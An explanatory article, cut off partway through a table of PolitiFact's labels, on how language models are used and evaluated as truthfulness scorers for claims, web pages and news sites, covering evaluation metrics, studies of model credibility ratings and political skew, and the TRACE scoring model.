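# Language models as truthfulness scorers for web content

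## What a truthfulness score is and how its accuracy is measured

A truthfulness score is a number or grade for how true a piece of content is. Professional fact-checkers have assigned such grades for years. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation launched in 2007, rates politicians' statements and viral posts on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce the same kind of grade for any text in seconds. Whether that grade is accurate depends on how the model reasons, what evidence it can find, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

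People already use chatbots this way. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and a third of those users ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. On X (formerly Twitter), users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 such requests in English to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 (cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?*, 2026).

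Human checkers cover far fewer claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collected PolitiFact's whole archive up to October 2024, a total of 24,611 claims. Eight months of requests on X outnumber these verdicts, which span some seventeen years, by about sixty to one, though some of the requests may concern the same posts. The supply of checkers isn't growing either. Ryan's *2026 census* for the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide; more than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025 and 10 started. The introduction to *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025), a yearly research meeting on automated checking, says there is too much information for human moderators to verify. That is true, but it doesn't show that a model can do the job instead.

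### Claims, pages and sources

A scorer could grade a claim, a page or a source. A claim is a single statement about the world that evidence could support or contradict. A page usually makes many claims, and a source is a whole website or publisher. *SciLander* (2022), a study of science news, makes the same distinctions and notes that an article may contain both correct and incorrect claims.

Claim scores and page scores for the same website can differ widely. For example, if 97% of the claims on a website are true, each page makes 20 claims, and the errors are independent, about 46% of the pages contain at least one false claim. A page can also mislead even when every claim on it is true, if the writer leaves out a fact that would change the reader's mind.

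Inferring a claim's truth from its source's reliability is no safer. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) matches health articles to fact-checked claims. A match counts as false if the article repeats a false claim and true if it contradicts one. Among the matches from unreliable sources, 22% were false and 17% true. Among those from reliable sources, 17% were false and 20% true. Most of the rest had no known verdict. Counting only the true and false matches, roughly 56% were false for unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones, so a source's reliability is weak evidence about a given claim. The gap might be wider across everything these outlets publish, since fact-checkers tend to pick claims that already look doubtful.

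True reports from reliable outlets can also be used to mislead. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, studied articles from reliable outlets that circulated on social media together with misinformation. These articles contained the misinformation's narratives more often than other articles from the same outlets did. A source rating gives both groups of articles the same score. The harm it misses may be large. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises research by Jennifer Allen and co-authors on misleading vaccine content that fact-checkers had not flagged. Per item, this content was less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but so many more people saw it that it produced more vaccine scepticism overall.

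### From a paragraph to a score

Most automated checkers follow roughly the same steps, and an invented paragraph shows them at work:

> The Arden Bridge opened in 1962 and is the longest in the county. The council closed it in March after engineers found cracks in two piers. Repairs will cost £4 million, twice what the council spent on roads last year. It is a disgrace.

The scorer first picks out the statements worth checking, a step that *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) calls check-worthiness detection. It excludes "It is a disgrace" because no document could settle it. The other three sentences contain two claims each, and the scorer has to separate them because one can be true while the other is false. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model being tested separates the claims itself before it looks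 for evidence.

The scorer then searches for evidence. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes a useful shortcut by first looking for an existing fact-check of the same claim. Nobody has fact-checked the claims about the Arden Bridge, so the scorer has to find documents and compare each claim with them.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1962 | County bridge register gives 1964 | False |
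| It is the longest in the county | No list of bridge lengths | Not enough evidence |
| The council closed it in March | Closure notice of 9 March | True |
| Engineers found cracks in two piers | Inspection report names two piers | True |
| Repairs will cost £4 million | Inspection report estimates £3.8–4.2 million | True |
| That is twice last year's road spending | Council accounts show £3.1 million | False |

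The scorer abstains on the second claim, meaning it gives no verdict because the evidence is insufficient. That leaves three true claims and two false ones. The last step is to turn these results into a score for the paragraph. Counting only the decided claims gives 60%, while counting all six gives 50%. A rule that fails any text containing a falsehood gives zero. One could also weight the claims by importance, in which case the wrong opening date would matter little and the wrong spending comparison, which the writer's complaint relies on, would matter a lot. The facts about the bridge don't determine which rule is right, so someone has to decide what a grade between true and false should mean.

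Early mistakes carry through to the final score. If the search had found only a local history page that repeats the date 1962, the scorer would have wrongly marked the first claim true, even while reasoning correctly from the evidence.

Many systems also write an explanation of the verdict. The explanation helps readers check the work, but it is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because a model can argue for a verdict it did not help reach. For example, the system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, whose task is to produce an article, receives the human fact-checker's verdict at the start and writes the article to support it.

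### Where the evidence comes from

A model that answers closed-book uses only what it learned in training, and it probably learned nothing about a county bridge. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps may help it notice that £4 million is not twice £3.1 million, but they don't give it any new documents. A model with web search sends queries to a search engine and reads the pages that come back, both good and bad.

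Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to a model before it answers. The documents can come from a web search or from curated evidence, a collection chosen in advance for quality. DeVerna and colleagues tested closed-book, reasoning and search models on PolitiFact claims, each with and without curated evidence, to distinguish the effect of better documents from that of better reasoning.

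### Accuracy, macro F1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers evaluate a scorer by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts humans gave to the same claims. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match. It is easy to understand, but a poor scorer can easily achieve high accuracy.

If 90 of 100 claims are false, a scorer that always answers "false" without reading them has an accuracy of 90%. A scorer that reads the claims and labels 8 of the 10 true ones and 78 of the 90 false ones correctly has an accuracy of 86%, so it is worse by this measure.

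Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each label's F1 combines precision and recall. For the label "true", precision is the share of the scorer's "true" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true claims that the scorer labels "true". F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

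| | Always answers "false" | Reads the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for the label "false" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| F1 for the label "true" | 0 | 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Wack and Warren cite a finding by Lee and colleagues that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are True or Mostly True. If those two labels counted as "true" and the other four, including Half True, counted as "not true", a scorer that always answered "not true" would be right about 89% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate, the share of false claims in the material.

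Macro F1 can also mislead, because what counts as a good score depends on the number of labels. On a six-label scale, a scorer that always gives the same answer can earn an F1 above zero on at most one label, so its macro F1 cannot exceed one sixth, or about 0.17. A macro F1 of 0.4 is far above that limit, but it is worse than the result from always giving the same answer in the two-label example above. Macro F1 also ignores how far a wrong label is from the right one, so calling a True claim Mostly True counts as much against a scorer as calling it Pants on Fire. Neither accuracy nor macro F1 measures calibration, the match between a scorer's stated confidence and how often it is right.

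Krippendorff's alpha measures how much several raters agree with one another beyond what chance would produce. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two fact-checkers label the same 100 claims and differ on 20 of them. If they used "true" and "false" equally often, two labels drawn at random from their pooled 200 would differ about 50% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. If 160 of the 200 labels were "true" instead, random pairs would differ only about 32% of the time, and alpha would fall to 0.38. The checkers agree on 80% of the claims in both cases, but alpha is lower in the second because chance alone would produce more of that agreement.

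### Human verdicts as the yardstick

Two early datasets set the pattern for reference labels. LIAR (2017) contains real-world claims from PolitiFact, while FEVER (2018) contains claims that people wrote for the dataset and paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Systems that do well on claims like FEVER's may not do as well on what people post. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested systems on several datasets, including one that pairs informal social-media claims about the climate with scientific evidence. On that dataset, the models tended to label the evidence insufficient when it supported the claim in different words.

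In both datasets, "correct" means matching the human label, but humans disagree, and how much they disagree depends on what they are judging. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), agreement (alpha) was 0.83 when experts sorted the sources that chatbots cited into types, such as scholarly or journalistic. It was 0.39 when experts judged whether individual claims were true or false. Much of the disagreement was over how strictly to read a claim, such as how many states count as "most states".

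Experts can disagree about a claim even when they all have the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each checked the same five claims against the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task. For three of the claims, all five experts found no relevant abstract. For the other two, the ten judgments split evenly over whether any abstract was relevant, so the experts disagreed before they got to whether the claims were true. Five claims is a very small sample.

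Fact-checkers can find it hard to explain how they get from evidence to a label. Several participants in *Show Me the Work* (2025) struggled to spell out their reasoning, and some spoke of gut feeling or instinct. Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, publish a verdict of a sentence or more instead of the kind of one-word label that some scorers have to reproduce.

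Errors in the reference labels limit what a test can show. If 10 of every 100 labels are wrong, a scorer that is always right will have a measured accuracy of 90%, while one that repeats the labellers' mistakes will have a measured accuracy of 100%. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 1,749 items from 14 datasets. The task in each was to say whether a document supports a statement. They judged 6.7% of the items to be mislabelled and another 9.1% to be ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones, the macro F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, rose from 0.76 to 0.86. MiniCheck, a small model built for the task, fell from second place to fifth.

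Some of that rise comes from the method. Seo and colleagues inspected by hand only the items on which at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label, so they could not find wrong labels that all four models agreed with. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other models may well make similar mistakes. The change in the ranking is harder to attribute to the method, and it is a reason not to give much weight to a lead of two or three points on a dataset whose labels nobody has rechecked.

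## Rating whole websites against expert judgments

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of whole news websites, found them highly consistent, and merged them into a list of 11,520 sites. Yang and Menczer (2023) used this list in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* to test whether language models rate sites as the experts do. The 2025 revision of their paper covers nine models from 2024, all since replaced by newer ones: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1-mini), three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

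The experts mostly judge how a site is run. NewsGuard, a company whose ratings went into the list, scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, which *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* describes. One is that the site does not repeatedly publish false content. Others concern corrections, deceptive headlines, advertising labels, and whether the site names its owners and writers, so a site can lose points without publishing anything false. NewsGuard counts a site as reliable if it scores 60 or more.

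### Nine models and 7,523 news sites

Some sites on the list no longer existed, so Yang and Menczer kept only the 7,523 that also appeared in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites. They gave each model a domain name, such as reuters.com, and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. They instructed it to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. The models had no access to the sites' content, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

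Yang and Menczer compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the correlation between two models averaged 0.79, while the correlation between a model and the experts averaged only 0.50. Correlations with the experts fell in a narrow range, from 0.45 for o1-mini and the smallest Llama to 0.55 for GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 reached 0.50.

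The models' ratings correlate with one another at 0.79 but with the experts' ratings at only 0.50. If the models agreed only because each agreed with the experts, two models would correlate at roughly 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25, so they evidently share a good deal that the experts don't. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from overlapping training data. Some of the agreement could also reflect real differences in quality that the experts missed. Either way, when three chatbots give the same answer about a website, the second and third answers add little to the first.

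Within each company's family, the smaller models answered −1 less often and were more likely to give a rating they had no basis for. All the models answered −1 more often for less popular sites. Yang and Menczer read the answers for 200 randomly chosen sites and found two kinds of clear error. In some answers the model mistook the site for a different organisation, and in others it failed to identify the site but rated it anyway.

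The site aldf.com, for example, belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund and rated it between 0.8 and 1. o1-mini, which made the most errors of the nine models, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash declined to rate it. Ranking the models by how many sites they cover would therefore favor those that rated a site they had misidentified over those that declined.

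### Reading a site or recalling its reputation

A model could do better if it read the site. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did worse on the outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

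Loru and colleagues then removed the homepage and gave the models only the web address. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the agreement with NewsGuard remained, which is good evidence that recall is enough to produce most of these ratings. It doesn't prove that models ignore the homepage text when they have it, and Gemini's ratings clearly agreed more with NewsGuard's when it was included.

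Loru and colleagues asked each model for keywords that justified its rating. For reliable outlets, the models gave terms such as "factual reporting", "transparency" and "local news". For unreliable ones, they gave "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and the words they picked out from the homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that summarised the content overlapped much more between the two groups than those that justified the ratings, which suggests that the models respond to tone and framing more than to topic. But the keywords a model gives may not reflect what determined its rating. A stronger test would be to rewrite a homepage in a calmer tone without changing its claims, and see whether the rating changes.

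A model that has tools for investigating a website may not use them. In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) built agents from Gemini and GPT that could open pages and search the web, and told them not to use prior knowledge. The Gemini agent examined specific articles for only 21% of the 71 outlets and searched the web for 23%. The GPT agent examined articles for 33% and searched the web for 20%.

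The published study used a stricter procedure. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and gave a verdict. Fifty people did the same with Italian news sites. On the 27 sites that both groups could rate, the agents identified every unreliable outlet but also labeled many reliable ones unreliable. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, so outperforming ordinary readers on this task is weak evidence of accuracy.

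Both groups ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion, but the agents that scored it had only the outlet's own pages. Without outside documents to check claims against, they could notice an implausible or inconsistent claim but would miss a well-written falsehood.

Recalling an outlet's reputation has some value because that reputation is partly a record of what the outlet has published. But a model can keep recalling a newspaper's old reputation for some time after the paper changes owners. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could also plant fake reviews of news sites for future models to learn from.

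Recall may also explain the best results in this area. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on 27 American and 20 German outlets. Correlations with the experts at Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, were 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. These are far above Yang and Menczer's 0.50, but the outlets were familiar enough to appear in opinion surveys. Rating services also appeared by name in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations and 0.04% of Llama's. Neves and colleagues conclude that the training data for these two models included the expert ratings, and that it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement comes from memory. Naming a rating service is weaker evidence of recall than reciting a score, but the concern is reasonable.

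### Political skew in the ratings

Yang and Menczer also looked for political bias in the ratings of 2,683 sites, using another team's measurements of whether Democrats or Republicans shared each site more on Twitter. Sites with left-leaning audiences tend to have higher expert ratings, so comparing raw model ratings would be misleading. They instead measured whether a model rated a site higher or lower than expected.

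With the ordinary prompt, all of the nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites to a statistically significant degree. Yang and Menczer then added one sentence telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when told they were Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when told they were Democrats. As Independents, four still favoured left-leaning sites and five showed no significant skew. Averaging the ratings from all three identities was about as accurate as using the Independent ratings alone. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell that the prompt included such a sentence.

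Loru and colleagues found a similar skew using a different method. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They attribute this to extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occurring together in training data, so a model may penalise legitimate conservative journalism for sharing vocabulary with conspiracy sites.

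Neves and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation, that the models' rankings follow the experts' rankings, which are closer to the left's. They compared both sets of rankings with surveys of how much each political camp trusts the same American outlets.

| Correlation of credibility ratings with | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
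| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

With only 27 outlets, the smaller figures are hard to distinguish from zero. Still, the experts' ratings are far closer to Democrats' ratings than to Republicans', so a model that copied the experts would look left-leaning. In Germany the pattern was less consistent, and Llama's ratings were closer to the liberal right's than to either left-wing camp's.

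I don't think copying can be the whole story, though.

Loru and colleagues found that language models rated right-leaning outlets lower than other outlets that NewsGuard had rated similarly. Yang and Menczer's measure also adjusts for experts' higher ratings of left-leaning sites. Models that simply copied the experts' ratings would not produce either result.

Evidence from outside the best-covered countries is thinner. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, gave nine models almost the same prompt about the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with human ratings, close to the American figures. But the human raters were 32 young people from journalism and media studies, and two outlets received a perfect average of 1.0, which seems to reflect a few generous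 answers rather than careful judgment.

Prama and Islam also report that six models gave higher ratings to outlets aligned with the Awami League, one of the two main parties. But the party labels came from the models. The human raters called 19 of the 20 outlets independent, and 10% to 80% of a model's labels differed from theirs, depending on the model. The result may reflect confusion about which outlets support which party as much as favouritism.

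All of these studies use human judgments as the standard, so none can show whether those judgments are fair. If one side's outlets publish more falsehoods, accurate raters and raters prejudiced against that side will both score them lower. Telling the two apart requires checking what the outlets publish.

### Scoring a site by its facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes an early attempt at Google to rate whole websites by accuracy. It defines a site's accuracy as the probability that a value the site gives for a fact is correct. Software extracts the facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A site isn't penalized for stating few facts if they are correct. By contrast, PageRank, Google's measure based on links between pages, mostly captures popularity, and gossip sites often score well on it.

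The difficulty is circular: one needs to know which facts are true to score the sites, and which sites are accurate to judge the facts. Dong and colleagues start with a guess and estimate each from the other in turn. Suppose three sites describe the invented Arden Bridge:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | 1964 | 1964 | 1962 |
| Length | 210 m | 210 m | 240 m |
| Engineer | Hale | not stated | Moss |

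Every site starts with an accuracy *A* of 0.8, and each fact has one true value and *n* = 10 possible false ones. Each site that gives a value multiplies that value's weight by *nA* ÷ (1 − *A*), which is 40 at the start. Two sites give 1964, so its weight is 40 × 40 = 1,600. The year 1962 has a weight of 40, and each of the nine years that no site mentions has a weight of 1. The probability of 1964 is therefore 1,600 ÷ 1,649, or 0.97. For the length, the same calculation gives Hale's and Moss's values a probability of 40 ÷ 89, or 0.45, each.

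Each site's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it gives. For site C, that is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.45) ÷ 3, or 0.17. The second round repeats the calculation with the new accuracies.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of site A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of site B | 0.80 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| Accuracy of site C | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the engineer was Hale | none yet | 0.45 | 0.78 |
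| Probability that the engineer was Moss | none yet | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The tie breaks in favour of Hale because site A agreed with another site on the first two facts. A third round raises the probability of Hale to 0.93, and further rounds bring it close to certainty, which is far too confident when only one site names Hale. The result is even less reliable if site B copied its two facts from site A, because their agreement is then no evidence of accuracy and site C may be right. The calculation assumes that sites are independent, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that detecting copying among billions of sources was an unsolved problem.

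In practice, extraction errors by the software were a bigger obstacle than false facts on the pages because they were far more common. Dong and colleagues' main contribution was to estimate the reliability of the extraction programs separately from that of the pages. In one of their examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of mixed quality return each answer 12 times. Once the model has inferred what each page states, the probability that he is American is 0.995, even if each page is only 60% accurate.

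The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted triples and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. A manual check of a subset supported the results. However, more than a billion pages yielded only one triple each, which is too little to judge a page, so the method pools pages from the same site. Triples also suit birth dates and nationalities better than disputed claims, so a site could get every birth date right and still be wrong about vaccines.

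Later work has returned to links. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) collected monthly snapshots of over 40 million web domains, with their text and more than a billion links between them. Its best model combines the text, the links and changes over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differ from the experts' ratings by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. The model can score a site that no expert has reviewed, as long as the site has text and links. But it learns from ratings of the same 11,520 sites that Yang and Menczer used, so it also learns any mistakes in those ratings.

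Kondrup and colleagues also report that accuracy at sorting credible from non-credible domains rose from 56% to 85%. The 85% mainly measures fraud detection, because roughly 650,000 of the 662,575 labelled domains come from datasets on phishing, in which fake sites try to steal passwords. Fewer than 5,000 come from datasets on misinformation.

### From a site's score to a single claim

Even a perfect source rating would be a poor guide to individual claims. Suppose 95% of a reliable outlet's claims are true and 70% of an unreliable outlet's are. Take 100 claims from each. A scorer that marks everything from the first outlet true and everything from the second false gets 95 + 30 = 125 of the 200 right, or 62.5%. A scorer that ignores the source and marks every claim true gets 165 right, or 82.5%. Judging by source catches 30 of the 35 false claims, but it misses the 5 from the reliable outlet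 and marks 70 true claims false. Marking all of an outlet's claims false is more accurate than marking them all true only if more than half of them are false.

A claim's source is better used as a starting point for checking it. In the Monant health data, the odds of a false rather than a true match were about 1.5 times as high for unreliable sources as for reliable ones. That difference might help in choosing which claims to check first, but a document that directly contradicts a claim should usually count for much more.

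A scorer may have no starting point for little-known sites. Only 41% of the sites received ratings from all nine of Yang and Menczer's models, and those were sites that experts had already reviewed and that ranked among the web's 5.5 million most popular. A new site has no reputation for a model to recall, few links, and perhaps too few checkable facts for Dong and colleagues' method. A scorer can decline to rate such a site, as GPT-4 did with aldf.com, or check the claims on the page.

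## Grading a page between true and false with the TRACE system

TRACE is a language model that reads a web article, gives it a reliability score from 0.1 (completely unreliable) to 1.0 (perfectly reliable), and explains the score in writing. It judges the article from its text alone, without looking for outside evidence. Its developers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called earlier versions WebTrust and TrueGL. The model has about one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so it is very small by current standards. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2025) describe in *TrueGL* how they trained it and built it into a search engine that shows a score beside each result.

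### How the training scores were made

The training data consists of 140,272 articles on 21 subjects, including history, animals and AI. Chandra and colleagues combined the ratings that NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media give to whole outlets, and gave every article its outlet's combined score without checking what the article said. All BBC articles, for example, got 0.9.

Most of the articles collected for TRACE came from reliable outlets, so the researchers had to create articles for the rest of the scale. For the bottom, they generated fluent fake articles that contradict common sense and scientific evidence. For the middle, they damaged real articles in eight ways. They showed several language models the original and damaged texts and asked how hard it would be to recover the original. They turned the answers into a multiplier for each kind of damage, and a damaged article's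 score is the original article's score times that multiplier.

| Damage | Multiplier | Score of a BBC article |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for their opposites, such as "is" for "is not" | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Changing or deleting the numbers | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Shuffling the words within some 20-word stretches | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Cutting words down to their stems | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Inserting nonsense words | 0.70 | 0.63 |
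| Misspelling common words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Adding stray punctuation | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Repeating words | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The finished dataset has 35 distinct scores, but only two of the eight kinds of damage, swapping opposites and changing numbers, reliably alter what an article claims. The other six mostly make it harder to read. A BBC article with every fact intact gets 0.56 if its words are cut to their stems, not much more than the 0.45 it gets if its numbers are wrong. The multiplier for changed numbers is the same whether the article contained one number or fifty. Swapping "is" for "is not" can make a false sentence true, but the score still falls.

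Chandra and colleagues trained IBM's Granite-1B on these scores for about 80 hours, cutting off each article at 2,240 tokens, or roughly 1,700 words. A separate copy of Granite without this training writes the explanations. It is given the article and the finished score and told to justify that score, so its explanation can't reveal how TRACE arrived at the number. In a survey of 53 people who tried the search engine, 70% rated their overall satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5, but satisfaction doesn't show whether the scores are accurate.

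The accuracy test used more than 1,100 further texts, which people and AI had scored together. The table shows the average gap between predicted and assigned scores, and R², the share of the variation in assigned scores that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average score would give an R² of 0, and a negative R² means the predictions were less accurate than that guess.

| | Average error | R² | Average error with examples in the prompt | R² with examples |
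|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE (as WebTrust) | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Olmo 1B | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −2.46 |
| Granite 1B without the training | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.60 | −3.59 | 0.29 | −0.76 |
| Best combination of fixed rules | 0.26 | 0.04 | – | – |

The best fixed rules counted names and numbers and measured how easy the text was to read. None of the other language models had trained on these scores, so TRACE's lead mainly shows that training on a set of labels helps a model reproduce them. Olmo's result is more informative because it reached 0.58 without that training, even though its answers often bunched at the two ends of the scale. Much of the variation may therefore be between texts that are obviously fake or garbled and texts that aren't.

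### Separating truth from style

To predict these scores, a model has to recognise how reputable outlets write, spot generated fakes and notice damaged text, such as shuffled words. It could do all of this without knowing whether any claim is true. Real misinformation rarely contains shuffled words, and a skilled writer can make it read like reputable reporting. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a fixed score per outlet ignores errors in particular articles and that the training data has too little fake news and scientific literature.

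A good test would change an article's truth while holding its style constant, and then do the reverse. One could score an accurate article and three altered copies of it.

| Copy | A scorer that tracks truth | A scorer that tracks style |
|---|---|---|
| One key fact replaced by an equally plausible falsehood | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Common words misspelled, facts intact | Score stays the same | Score falls |
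| Same claims rewritten in the style of a tabloid | Score stays the same | Score falls |

The most useful figure would be how often the scorer ranks the accurate article above the copy with the false fact. TRACE might beat the 50% expected from guessing, since Granite learned some facts before Chandra and colleagues trained it further. The articles should come from outlets that are absent from the training data, but that isn't enough on its own, because a model could recognise the style that reputable outlets share.

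Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) have already produced suitable material in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They collected language models' answers to 6,733 questions and had a model falsify the most important fact in each, changing as little else as possible. In one answer, Geronimo's tribe changes from Apache to Sioux and the rest of the paragraph stays the same. Both versions read equally well, so a scorer that rates the accurate one higher must be using something besides style.

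### What a score of 0.6 could mean

A scorer that passed this test would still need a definition of its number. Here are five candidates, applied to the invented Arden Bridge.

| What the number measures | What might earn a middling score |
|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | An article in which six of ten claims match the records |
| Closeness to the true value | "The bridge is 300 metres long", when it is 210 |
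| How little the omissions mislead | "Repairs will cost £4 million", when a government grant will pay most of it |
| Strength of the evidence | "Hale designed the bridge", when the only support is one local history page |
| Probability that the claim is true | "Hale designed the bridge", when the records conflict but slightly favour Hale |

Partial correctness and probability are especially easy to confuse. Suppose a post makes five claims about the bridge, and the records show that exactly three are right. Another post says Hale designed the bridge, and a scorer puts the chance of that at 60%. Both posts could get 0.6. But the first post is definitely wrong as a whole, and more research won't change its score. The claim about Hale is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and a newly found signed drawing could move its score close to 1 or 0.

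A list with two wrong facts is never fully correct, but about 60 of every 100 claims like the one about Hale should be, if the scorer's probabilities are good. Comparing scores with how often claims prove right therefore tests probabilities, not partial correctness. A reader of the list needs to know which two facts are wrong, while a reader of the claim about Hale needs better evidence.

Probability doesn't capture the strength of the evidence either. A scorer might put a claim at 60% after seeing one unsigned web page, or after reading forty records that conflict. In the first case, the next document should usually move the estimate much more, and abstaining makes more sense.

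Philosophers study closeness to the truth under the name truthlikeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with the eight planets of the solar system. Saying there are nine is false, but much closer to the truth than saying there are nine billion. Among true claims, "between seven and nine" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more". A page full of claims like "zero or more" would be entirely correct but nearly useless, so a scorer that only counts errors rewards writers for saying very little.

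How accurate an article needs to be depends on what the reader wants to know. If the Arden Bridge opened in 1964 and an article gives 1962, the two-year error hardly matters to a tourist, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the bridge predates a 1963 building code.

Counting true and false statements may not get around this, because a version of it proposed by the philosopher Karl Popper failed. Popper said that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Part of the reason is that if a theory implies a falsehood F, adding a new truth T makes it also imply "F and T", which is a new falsehood. Later philosophers responded by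 counting only relevant consequences, or by giving some more weight than others.

The count also depends on how one divides up the facts. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" has three. But one could also describe the weather by answering whether it is hot, whether heat and rain are both present or both absent, and whether heat and wind are both present or both absent. The true answers are all yes. "Cold, dry and still" gives no, yes and yes, which is one mistake, while "cold, rainy and windy" gives three.

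These questions are unnatural, but a program that splits an article into claims also has to choose how to divide it. Wanner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this choice affects the score.

Degrees of truth are different again. Some philosophers use them for vague words. For example, "the bridge is long" might be true to a degree even when everyone knows that the bridge measures 210 metres. More evidence would not settle whether it is long, because the uncertainty is about the word "long". The experts in *NewsBench* had this kind of problem when they disagreed over how many states count as "most states".

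### PolitiFact's six labels

PolitiFact's scale mixes several of these meanings. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines the labels roughly as follows.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
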